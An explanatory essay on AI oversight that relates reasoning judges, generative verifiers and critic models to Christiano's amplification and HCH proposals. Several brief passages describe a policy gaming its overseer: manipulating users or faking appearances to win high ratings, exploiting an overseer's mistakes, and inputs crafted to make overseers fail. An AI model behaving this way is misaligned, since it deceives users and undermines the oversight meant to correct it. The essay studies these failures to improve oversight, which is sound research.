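# Reasoning AI judges as a partial form of amplification

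## The overseer, the judge and what amplification promised

A reasoning judge is a language model that reads another model's answer, writes out reasoning about it, and then scores it or ranks it against a rival answer. Developers use these judges to compare models and, increasingly since 2024, to train them through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model called the policy produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the policy more likely to give answers like the highly rewarded ones. The overseer decides how good the policy's answers are, and can be a person, a model, or people and models together. If the overseer mistakes a bad answer for a good one, the policy learns to give more answers like it.

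Overseeing a policy gets harder as the policy gets better. A person can check a short summary, but a long proof is harder to check, and a plan for a national economy is almost impossible. In the 2010s, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed a proposal called amplification, which would make the overseer more capable by giving it many AI assistants to consult on subquestions. A reasoning judge also works towards a verdict before giving one, but usually no person chooses the subquestions or weighs the subanswers. How much of amplification the judge retains depends on what amplification promised and which of its parts were needed to fulfil those promises.

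### Acting on considered approval

Christiano began in 2014 with a thought experiment about a person, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed. A goal-directed agent instead pursues an outcome, such as winning at chess, by whatever moves bring it about. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves Hugh would judge good, and it may well lose to an opponent whose moves Hugh cannot follow.

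That is a drawback, because the agent's decisions are no better than the weaker of the two parties could manage. In exchange, Christiano wanted tolerance of mistakes. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the fault from its users, but if Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and Hugh notices. Hugh needs to be somewhat better than Arthur at judging Arthur's next action, but he doesn't need the wisdom to evaluate the whole future of the world. The two can then improve together.

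All of this depends on the words "at length", because Hugh's first reaction is a poor substitute for his considered one. This is partly because it is noisy. If he estimates what a cup of coffee is worth to Alice by guessing how happy she will be in a year with it and without it, then subtracting, the result is almost entirely error. Christiano's remedy was to ask for a comparison of two actions instead of a score for each. Tricks, threats, confusing interfaces and arguments that persuade without informing can also distort quick approval. Hugh may seldom meet these ordinarily, but a training procedure that searches hard for high ratings will tend to find them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes an agent that learns to maximise users' reported satisfaction and ends up maintaining fraudulent appearances or manipulating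 users into giving high ratings.

Careful human approval is also scarce. Training requires far more verdicts than people can give thoughtfully, so developers collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model, a reward model, to predict the rest. A plain reward model outputs a score immediately, and it has mostly learned to predict people's quick ratings, including their blind spots. Once language models could follow written instructions, developers began to ask them for verdicts directly, and then to let them reason in writing first. This written reasoning takes the place of Hugh's long consideration in Christiano's scheme, but Arthur estimates what Hugh would conclude after thinking, while a judge reports what a model concludes after generating some text. The judge's verdict reflects human judgment through the model's training data and instructions.

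### Amplify^H(X)

Let H be a human expert and X the model in training. Amplify^H(X) is the composite system of H and several copies of X. Given a question, H thinks of a helpful subquestion, puts it to a copy of X, reads the subanswer, and then thinks of another. After a fixed number of rounds, H answers the original question. Christiano illustrated the idea with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. X can't answer this on its own, but it can tell H that solubility is measured by how much dissolves in a fixed amount of water, and that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. From these subanswers, H concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

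With a person inside every answer, the composite is too slow to use. So X learns to produce in one go what the composite produces in many steps, which is distillation. A better X makes a better composite, and the loop starts again. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel:

1. Draw a question, let H answer it with X's help, and store the transcript: the question, every subquestion and subanswer, and the final answer.
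2. Train a second model, H′, on these transcripts to predict what H does, meaning which subquestion H asks next and what H answers in the end.
3. Draw many more questions, let H′ play H's part in Amplify^H′(X), and store each question with its answer.
4. Train X by supervised learning (imitation of examples) on the stored questions and answers.

H′ is meant to save the expert's time. It only has to learn how H splits questions and combines subanswers, which takes much less data than learning to solve the problems. It also needs new transcripts throughout training, because the subanswers H reacts to change as X improves.

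One of their tasks shows the loop at work. A permutation σ of 64 items is a rule that sends each item to an item, with no two going to the same place. The model receives σ and a question such as "where does x end up after thirteen applications?", written σ¹³(x). The splitting rule halves the number of applications and adds one if the number is odd:

- σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))
- σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x))
- σ³(x) = σ(σ(σ(x)))

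To find σ¹³(x), the expert asks one copy of X for σ⁶(x), gets y, asks another copy for σ⁶(y), and looks up one more application of σ. The look-up is a "primitive question", which is always answered correctly. Early in training, X's replies about σ⁶ are worthless. But two or three applications need only look-ups, so the composite gets those right from the beginning, and X learns them by imitation. Once X can do σ³, the composite can do σ⁶, and X learns that, then σ¹³ in the same way. Training never expands the full tree of sub-questions, because each training answer splits the question only once and relies on what X has already learned for the rest. The trained X need not retain the tree either, and may answer by a shortcut that doesn't resemble it.

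Errors compound with depth. If X is right about σ⁶ 95% of the time and its errors are independent, two such answers are both right about 90% of the time, and the composite can hardly get σ¹³ right more often than that. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this: the composite at each depth was slightly less accurate than X at the depth below, and X was always less accurate than the composite it was imitating.

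### The 2018 experiment and its limits

The other four tasks were also algorithmic. X had to evaluate a variable defined through a chain of assignments, add up a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern, find the distance between two points in a directed graph, and find which labelled tree a point belongs to. X read the whole permutation or graph, while H and H′ saw only questions, subanswers and looked-up facts. As a baseline, the experimenters trained a model directly on the correct answers.

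Amplification learned all five tasks, with at most a modest slowdown compared with that baseline. Direct training required tens of millions of correct answers from the expert, while amplification required only example decompositions. Christiano and colleagues round the number of decompositions to tens of thousands; their count per task ranges from 6,000 for the assignments to 24,000 for the graph distances. Amplification needed about twice the computation per question during training, because producing each new training answer takes between three and ten calls to X and H′, and X trains on that answer about ten times before the system discards it.

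H was a hand-coded algorithm, not a person, and it split every question correctly. OpenAI, where the work took place, explained that a real person would introduce complications and that it had left this for later. The result shows that the loop stays stable and learns efficiently when the decomposition is known and perfect. It doesn't show whether people can decompose a messy question at all, or whether a model could learn how they do it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged both points. They argued for the real-world case by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They also noted that the method needs only a small improvement at each step, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

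Another simplification, training X to imitate the composite's answers, matters more for judges. For many important applications, Christiano and colleagues expected instead to learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and train X to maximise it. An AI judge in reinforcement learning is used in this second way, which the 2018 experiment did not test. The difference is large because a model that maximises an overseer's score gains by finding more of the overseer's mistakes, whereas a model that imitates the overseer copies them at roughly the rate at which they occur.

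### HCH, the limit of the loop

Repeated amplification, if distillation loses nothing, approaches an ideal that Christiano named HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In this ideal, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, and so on without end. They form a tree of people who each think for a short time, pass questions down and pass answers up. The tree is far too large to run. Even if each person asked only five subquestions and the tree stopped ten levels below Hugh, the bottom level would have nearly ten million people.

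Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. It defines the right verdict for the overseer as the one the tree would return, which avoids having to first list everything people care about.

Whether the tree returns good verdicts is a different matter. Christiano's own hard case is a textbook on general relativity, written by copies of a person who works for one day and has never met calculus. If no single copy can come to understand the theory in a day, the understanding has to lie spread across many copies, who must nonetheless write individual sentences that are correct. He called it a hard problem and offered no solution. Buildable versions, in which a predictor or a reinforcement learner stands in for the copies, carry a further limit, since they cannot be more capable than the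 learner inside them. (What such a tree can compute in principle, and whether one long chain of reasoning can match it, is a question for complexity theory.)

### Six promised benefits

The case for amplification depends on the overseer having six properties: greater capability than it would have unaided, reliability, security, informed oversight, a standard that stays human, and iteration. An AI judge could have only some of these.

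Capability is the plainest of amplification's promises. Amplification turns a system A into a system A⁺ that answers better, however much longer it takes. Christiano called a policy C reachable from A if a chain of policies leads from A to C, each no better than the amplified version of the one before it. He also looked for obstructions, levels of capability that no amount of repetition would get past. In his toy example, a person's brain stores a random function on strings of bits, and the only way to learn a value is to feed him the string at one bit per second. If each round of amplification lasts N seconds, no number of copies or rounds will reveal the value for a string of N + 1 bits. Some real judgement may be like that, if it takes a person months of immersion to form. Capability is simpler to test in an AI judge, by checking whether it correctly grades answers that the same model,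 or a person, misgrades without the extra steps.

Reliability means fewer random errors, and amplification on its own reduces it. An answer built from ten subanswers, each with an independent 1% chance of being badly wrong, contains a bad part almost 10% of the time. Christiano proposed fixing this with a vote. Three copies discuss the question, each proposes an action and approves or rejects each of the three proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, two or more fail together with probability of about 3ε², or 3 in 10,000 when ε is 1%. A single failure among the three is much more common, at about 3%, and the result then depends on whether the two sound copies can recognise a good proposal. Engineers who run a calculation three times and take the majority answer can expect sound runs to agree. Open questions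 have many good answers, so sound copies may disagree, and then the vote doesn't help. The vote also fails if the faulty copy is much cleverer than the others, or if the copies fail together. Random error matters less for a judge than for a decision-maker in one respect. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that errs at random 1% of the time shifts the average reward for any action by at most 0.01, so the policy still gets the most reward by avoiding plainly bad actions.

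Security, by contrast, concerns flaws that particular inputs trigger. If an overseer goes wrong whenever it reads a certain phrase, ten copies that read the phrase will all go wrong, and taking a vote among them will not help. Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find such an input, and he wanted each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty. His later post *Universality and security amplification* describes the aim as a group that is harder to attack than any of its members, where an attack is a series of messages after which an agent stops cooperating. He proposed dividing the input so that no copy reads all of it. One copy sees a word, another sees an abstract description of a sentence, and a third reasons about whether a conclusion follows from premises that it knows only through other copies' answers. An attacker then has little control over what any copy reads.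 Christiano later conceded that this scheme cannot work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible. He also worried that an argument could survive every level of review if it convinced the reader, the record of the reader being convinced also looked sound, and so on. Even if the policy does not intend to attack, training that favours whatever scores well will drift towards the overseer's flaws.

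Informed oversight requires the overseer to know everything the policy knows that is relevant to whether its answer is good. Christiano's example was an agent asked to paint something original. An overseer that has not seen the pictures the agent learned from cannot tell whether the painting is original or plagiarized, however good its taste. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes described the general aim of an alignment technique as creating an overseer that knows everything the model knows, and she presented debate (in which two models argue before a judge) as another way to do this. Amplification may not fully meet this condition, even though its overseer consults copies of the model it is judging, because what a model has absorbed into its weights may shape its answers without coming out when someone asks. Christiano treated informed oversight as a problem that amplification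 needs solved at least as much as one that it solves. Marking down every answer the overseer cannot follow would not solve it, since that would also rule out good actions that work for reasons nobody can yet explain. A judge that is weaker than the policy, or from a different family of models, is at a greater disadvantage, with no guarantee of knowing what the policy knows.

The human standard comes from H's place in the composite. Christiano and colleagues had no outside measure of a good answer, and wrote that the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies of X". In their example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, copies of X can estimate costs, forecast ridership and list risks. H combines these subanswers and makes the value judgement of how much inconvenience to one district a saving elsewhere is worth. This is how X learns H's values along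 with the facts. H's part shrinks even within the proposal. H′ replaces H for most of the training, and Christiano and colleagues expected a sophisticated X to take over the choice of subquestions too. Christiano later remarked that the human is not really essential and that the process could instead begin from some simple core of cooperative reasoning. A typical AI judge has no H at the point of combination, so any human standard it has is inherited.

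Iteration was meant to extend the other benefits beyond the first round. Each distilled X goes back into the composite, so the overseer that judges the next policy is always somewhat stronger than the policy. A judge that stays fixed while the policy trains against it isn't guaranteed to stay stronger, however good it is at the start. Oversight also has to be affordable. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, a developer who wants to spend less on oversight than on running the policy can score fewer than one in ten of the policy's answers, and needs learning methods that work with the rest unscored.

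These benefits compete, and Christiano worked out when two of them can coexist. In his model, a round of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification divides the error rate by R but lowers capability by Δ. Holding the error rate steady then takes log R′ / log R reliability rounds for every capability round, so the system makes progress only if Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R. If a capability round multiplies errors by 10 and a reliability round divides them by 100, one reliability round offsets the errors from two capability rounds, and it must lower capability by less than those two raise it. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but by no means certain, that some procedure meets this condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano’s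 capability amplification proposal* that the answer to each difficulty seemed to aggravate another, and that he could see no single concrete setup, with every variable fixed at once, in which the whole scheme worked.

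## How reasoning judges, generative verifiers and critics reach a score

Every method in this family is an alternative to the plain reward model, which takes a question x and an answer y and returns one number in a single pass through the network. When answers are simply right or wrong, the number is r(x, y) = sigmoid(z), where z is the model's raw output for one reserved token and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The training penalty is −log r for a correct answer and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer is about 6.9 if the model scores it at 0.999 and about 0.1 if the model scores it at 0.1. When people have only said which of two answers they prefer, developers usually train the model so that the gap between its two scores predicts the choice. The probability that people prefer a to b is then sigmoid(r_a − r_b),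 a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model.

A plain model takes little compute to run and can be very accurate, but it does all its checking in one pass, and running it again produces the same number. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Tim, who cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month plus two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for bundling. The two services come to $16, so Tim saves $34. One solution misreads the $10 as the price of both services together, which makes the bundle $8 and the savings $42. The plain model scored that solution at 0.999, while a model that wrote out its checks first scored it at 0.0015.

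### The probability of "Yes"

The model that caught the error is a generative verifier. In its simplest form it reads the question, the solution and the words "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next word. This change of format gains little by itself: Zhang and colleagues found it level with the plain model or slightly better. The larger gain came from having the verifier write a rationale v before it answers, going through the solution step by step. Since the model samples its words at random, a second run produces a different rationale and a different probability, and the final score averages K of them:

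score(x, y) = (1/K) × [p("Yes" | x, y, v₁) + … + p("Yes" | x, y, v_K)]

Another of their problems shows what the averaging does. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The problem asks what percentage of her time she spent editing. The correct answer is 1.5 / 7.5, or 20%. The candidate solution adds up the hours correctly but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. The plain model gave it 0.84. Suppose the verifier runs with K = 4 and produces the four probabilities below, which are invented for illustration.

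| Rationale | What it concludes | Probability of "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v₁ | The last step divides minutes by hours | 0.02 |
| v₂ | A fresh calculation gives 20%, which doesn't match | 0.05 |
| v₃ | The total of 7.5 hours is right, and so is the rest | 0.90 |
| v₄ | The 90 minutes should be 1.5 hours | 0.03 |
| | **Average** | **0.25** |

If the verifier had drawn only v₃, it would have approved the solution. The average score is 0.25, well below that of a correct solution that averages, say, 0.8. This gap is enough for best-of-N, the use Zhang and colleagues had in mind, in which a generator writes N solutions, the verifier scores them all, and the one with the highest score is selected. Their real verifier averaged 32 rationales and gave this solution 0.2498. They call the procedure majority voting, but it takes a mean, so one rationale with a score far from the others still changes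 the result.

One published rationale for Carol's problem also marks the previous step as wrong for not converting 90 minutes into hours, although that step had already added 1.5 hours. The verdict was right even though one of the reasons for it was wrong, and the score depends only on the final "Yes" or "No".

To train the verifiers, Zhang and colleagues took about 7,200 grade-school problems, had the model Gemini 1.0 Pro write 50 solutions to each, and kept at most 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions per problem. The same Gemini model then wrote the rationales, given a correct solution for reference, which made errors easier to find. The researchers threw out rationales that reached the wrong verdict. The verifiers, smaller Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, learned to imitate the remaining rationales without seeing the reference solutions. Training them to write correct solutions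 as well improved their checking up to a point.

The headline results need some care. On grade-school problems the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%, but the 73% is what the generator achieves with no verifier at all. The comparison with a plain model is closer. Zhang and colleagues tested both on harder mathematics than either had trained on:

| Subject | Generator alone | With plain model | With generative verifier |
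| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any verifier. Written reasoning adds between 0.5 and 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder subjects. It can also reduce the number of candidate solutions needed. On competition problems, the generative verifier needed 6.4 times fewer candidates to match the plain model's performance with 32.

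The verifier most clearly resembles amplification in two string-handling tasks, where a program wrote the training rationales. One task is to join the last letters of a list of words. For "Jacob, Vivian", the rationale asks whether the answer has as many letters as there are words, then whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob", and so on, answering yes or no each time. These are true subquestions, and the program that wrote them plays the same role as the hand-coded expert in Christiano's 2018 experiment. The K samples also come from several copies of one model, but the copies don't exchange information. Each one reads the whole solution and answers all its own subquestions, and their results are combined only by averaging. H, by contrast, could ask another question when two subanswers conflict.

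### A critique before the number

In the same month, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) added a written critique to the plain model while keeping its numerical output. The model first writes a critique c of the answer y to a question x. A scoring layer then reads all three, so the score is r(x, y, c) instead of r(x, y). The model learns from preference pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues taught their verifier which solutions were correct. Its training critiques came from a much more capable model and were not filtered for correctness, which Zhang and colleagues expected to cause problems on reasoning tasks.

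Ankner and colleagues reported gains over plain models on RewardBench of 4.65 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 with a 70-billion-parameter one. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs from chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and the judge has to pick the better answer in each pair.

Those gains proved hard to reproduce under other conditions. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the design on a 27-billion-parameter model and compared it with a plain model trained on the same base with compatible data. Adding the critique raised the score by 0.3 points on RewardBench and by 0.1 on average over four benchmarks. Sampling eight critiques and combining their scores added another 0.3 points. The critiques varied a lot from sample to sample, but the scores hardly changed. This suggests that the scoring layer had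 learned to rely mostly on the question and answer rather than the critique, which would make the model closer to a plain reward model than it looks.

This is a weak form of amplification, because the critic and the scorer are two roles inside one model and the scorer can't send the critique back with a question. Unlike a generative verifier, though, this design has a separate step for weighing the subanswers.

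### Critics for human reviewers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a model writes critiques and a person gives the verdict. The model, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and a piece of code and comments on the faults it finds, attaching each comment to a quoted passage. One task asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass.

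Reviewers who can't find the bugs in a piece of code can't tell a good critique of it from a bad one, which makes it hard to train a critic on their judgments. The OpenAI team therefore had contractors insert the bugs. A contractor edited working code to add a subtle bug, described it as if reporting it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what they should contain. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it. Twice during the months of data collection, the team gave the contractors a newer critic to test their bugs against.

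At the end comes a search. The system forces the critic to begin each comment with a quoted passage, generates 28 critiques in all, and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + weight × number of quoted passages.

A larger weight yields longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

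Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT and a ChatGPT model not trained to write critiques both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the difference to people writing shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. They also estimated that matching CriticGPT's performance by increasing model size alone would take about 30 times as much pre-training computation.

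Critics reported nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT. When contractors started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer invented faults, and much more thorough than those people wrote alone. For a given number of false claims, these teams of contractor and critic found more bugs than the critic did alone at any setting. People contributed mainly by filtering the critic's comments, which fits how often they deleted them.

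McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted faults the critic invented. Even so, a fair amount of the "flawless" data seems to have had serious faults.

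The critic gives no score, so these results don't show a gain over a plain reward model in the way the other methods' results do. McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to test whether a policy trained on critic-assisted ratings writes better code, which is the test that would matter. They also warned that critics could introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

Of these methods, CriticGPT keeps the most of Amplify^H(X), because a person still reads the subanswers and makes the decision. But the person doesn't choose the subquestions, and there is only one round. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, a relative of amplification in which AI assistants help people evaluate the next generation of assistants. Researchers later studied whether critics can be trained to win against the policy, and whether a weak judge benefits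 from them.

### Principles, critiques and a vote

The verifiers and critique-then-score models of 2024 learned to reason by imitating examples. A model trained this way picks up the habits of whatever wrote the examples, including giving reasons that don't support the verdict. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested reinforcement learning as the next step, and in 2025 it became the main way to train a reasoning judge. With this method, the judge generates its own reasoning, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct verdict.

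DeepSeek's version, which Liu and colleagues developed with researchers at Tsinghua University, adds a step at the start. Given a question x and answers y₁ … y_n, the judge first writes a list of principles p suited to the question, such as factual accuracy for one question and tone for another. It then writes a critique C that applies these principles to the answers and ends with a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. A simple rule extracts the scores S₁ … S_n from C.

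Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of principles matters. They first asked existing models to write their own principles and then judge by them. For GPT-4o this made almost no difference on a set of hard chat questions (76.1% correct without principles, 75.9% with them). When they kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%, and for the smaller model Gemma-2-27B it rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. Some of that rise is due to the filter's use of the correct answers, but the result still suggests that a judge would gain from learning to write better principles.

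Training has two stages. In the first, the judge makes several attempts at each question and trains on the correct ones, and the researchers discard questions it always gets right. For hard questions, they also tell the judge which answer is best and have it write a justification, but these hinted attempts sometimes skip the reasoning. The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples, with a reward of +1 if the judge gives the best answer a higher score than every other answer and −1 otherwise.

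At the time of use, the judge runs k times with the answers in a different order each time, and adds up the scores:

S*ᵢ = Sᵢ,₁ + Sᵢ,₂ + … + Sᵢ,ₖ

If three runs give answers A and B the scores (7, 5), (4, 6) and (8, 5), A wins by 19 to 16, although the second run preferred B. The sum also allows finer distinctions than a single score on a 10-point scale. To filter out bad runs, Liu and colleagues trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a run's principles and critiques had led to the correct verdict. They then sum the scores from only the half of the runs that this model rates highest.

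They trained rival designs on the same base model with compatible data, so their results are one of the fairer comparisons available. Besides RewardBench, they used RMB, another benchmark for reward models, and PPE. PPE's Preference half records which answers people chose, and its Correctness half contains problems with known solutions. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Judge (27 billion parameters) | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Mean |
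| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique, then score | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Principles, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Principles, 32 runs with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The principle-writing judge has the higher mean score, and removing the principles lowered its score by 2.4 points in a single run. But the plain model scored higher on both halves of PPE, even against 32 filtered runs. Its lead was largest on problems with known solutions, where written reasoning might have been expected to help most. It scored much lower on RMB. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that plain models are strong in some domains and weak in others, and that principles produce a more even judge. Part of the gain from 32 runs did not come from reasoning. Adding the runs' scores together brought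 the mean to 71.0, and the other 1.8 points came from the meta reward model, a plain model that returns one number.

The list of principles is the closest these judges come to H's choice of subquestions, because the judge chooses what to check for each question. The vote uses several copies, and the meta reward model separately checks their work. But no copy receives just one principle to apply. Each run chooses the principles, applies them and adds up the result, so a run that omits safety from its principles also leaves it out of the score, and only the other runs can make up for that.

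### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning of this kind requires labels showing which answer is better. These are easy to produce for mathematics, but for open questions somebody has to supply them, and human labels are expensive. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, created the labels synthetically. The researchers took 17,000 requests that users had sent to chatbots and had a model distort each one slightly. An answer to the distorted request is fluent but doesn't fit the original, so it serves as the worse of the pair. If the user asked for a packing list for a week in Norway in winter, the worse answer might be a good list for summer. Another 5,000 pairs came from competition mathematics, where the worse answer had a wrong final result.

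The judge, called J1, reads the request and both answers, writes its thoughts and names a winner. Its reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Judges that compare pairs often favour whichever answer comes first, so Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that gives 1 only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that always chooses the first answer averages 0.5 under the simple rule and 0 under the strict one. In an 8-billion-parameter J1, the strict rule reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on PPE Correctness. Another version scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, so their order has no effect. It was trained on the same pairs and rewarded when the better answer got the higher score. Its remaining fault was that it gave both answers the same score 9.4% of the time.

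During training, J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer, compare both candidate answers with it and recheck its first impression, without being taught how to judge. This usually takes about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Comparisons with plain models are less clean here than in DeepSeek's study, because size and data differ. The 70-billion-parameter J1 got 69.6% on PPE overall, against 67.5% for DeepSeek's plain model with 27 billion parameters and more than ten times as many training pairs. At 8 billion parameters J1 got 59.8%, slightly behind a plain model of the same size at 60.9%, though that one had trained on a million pairs. It is more informative to compare J1 with the model it started from, which could already reason when prompted:

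| 70-billion-parameter model | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training, prompted to judge | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| After training (J1) | 66.3 | 72.9 |

Training improved judgement of right and wrong answers by 7.2 points and agreement with human preferences by 0.4. The manufactured pairs may explain some of this difference, because an answer to the wrong question has a definite fault, and a judge can learn to find such faults without learning much about which of two decent answers people prefer. The smaller J1 gained 3.9 points in agreement with human preferences, so the pattern isn't uniform.

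Several other judges from the same period, including RM-R1 and JudgeLRM, share J1's basic design. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested open judges of 7 to 16 billion parameters on five benchmarks in *Beyond Length Scaling*. JudgeLRM averaged 68.8%, the best version of RM-R1 70.1% and a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's judge 65.2%. Skywork-Reward, a plain model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 76.5%. The results show that a well-trained plain model could still beat reasoning judges of similar size in 2026, but they don't show that reasoning hurts, because the judges started from different base models and learned from different data.

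J1 generates a subquestion ("what would a correct solution look like?") and answers it itself to produce the reference answer, and its several sampled verdicts play the role of the copies in amplification. But J1 gets no supervision of its intermediate steps, whereas H′ gets it from H's transcripts. J1's reward depends only on the final verdict, so a judge that reaches the correct verdict through false criticism gets the same reward as one that reaches it through valid criticism.

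Judges in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and *EnGRICH* (2026) write a brief critique and then choose A or B. *EnGRICH* also compares the critique with what people wrote about the same pair. A language model turns the human feedback into a checklist of three to seven points, extracts the separate claims from the judge's critique, and matches claims to points one to one. The score is 2M / (a + h), where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims and h is the number of points. A critique with four claims, three of which fully match points on a five-point checklist, scores 6/9, or 0.67. Adding claims that match no point raises a and lowers the score.

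### Breadth and depth

Training judges on the verdict alone leaves open what kind of reasoning they should learn. Most work up to 2025 simply made the reasoning longer. *Beyond Length Scaling*, from researchers at the City University of Hong Kong, the technology company Tencent and the university MBZUAI, distinguishes two ways to use the extra length. A judge can consider more criteria, which the paper calls breadth, or examine fewer criteria more thoroughly, which it calls depth.

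The researchers built training examples of both styles, breadth and depth. They first split ordinary rationales into small units, each with a principle, a judgement and a minor verdict ("clarity: B explains the terms, so B is better"). For breadth, they sampled several independent rationales for the same pair, had a language model merge them and remove duplicates, and dropped the least frequent principles. For depth, a model first solved the task itself, then used its solution to rewrite its judgements on at most three principles. The two styles were similar in length, at about 820 and 700 tokens per verdict, so length is not the main reason for differences between them.

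They then trained 8-billion-parameter judges on each style, on a mixture (breadth for questions of taste, depth for questions of fact), and on ordinary rationales for comparison. The table shows average accuracy after imitation alone and after adding reinforcement learning on verdicts.

| Training rationales | Preference, imitation | Correctness, imitation | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
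| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixture | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After imitation, each style helps on one kind of question and hurts on the other. In one of the paper's examples, two chatbots were asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one answered in English and the other in Japanese. The broad judge checked the language and chose the Japanese answer, while the deep judge focused on the history and chose the English one. In another example, a chemistry question, the broad judge preferred a long answer with a factual error, but the deep judge, which had worked out the reaction first, did not.

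*Beyond Length Scaling* concludes that the right style depends strictly on the task, but in its own results after reinforcement learning, the deep judge caught up completely with the broad judge on preferences, at 71.0%, while the broad judge stayed far behind on correctness. Solving the problem first therefore seems to be a good habit in general, and listing more criteria a useful addition where taste matters. The mixed judge also learned to match its style to the type of question. It did so 73% of the time after imitation and 95% after reinforcement learning, although the reward took no account of style. Its overall average on the five benchmarks was 79.4%, ahead of the plain Skywork model.

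The breadth examples also come closer to the original loop than anything else here. Several copies of a model examine the same pair, another model call combines their findings, and a single judge then learns to write the combined result in one go. This is one round of amplification followed by distillation, but the researchers did not use the improved judge to produce better examples for a successor. Each copy also still worked on the whole question rather than a separate part of it.

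### From benchmarks to training runs

Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Tencent took part in the main studies above, so the large laboratories take these judges seriously. Their papers mostly report how accurately a judge picks the better answer, not how well a policy performs after training on its scores. *Generative Verifiers* left the use of such verifiers in reinforcement learning to future work. DeepSeek's paper of April 2025 did the same for its judge, which works best with 32 runs per verdict, and named efficiency as a remaining difficulty. Neither paper is evidence that a released model learned from a judge of this kind.

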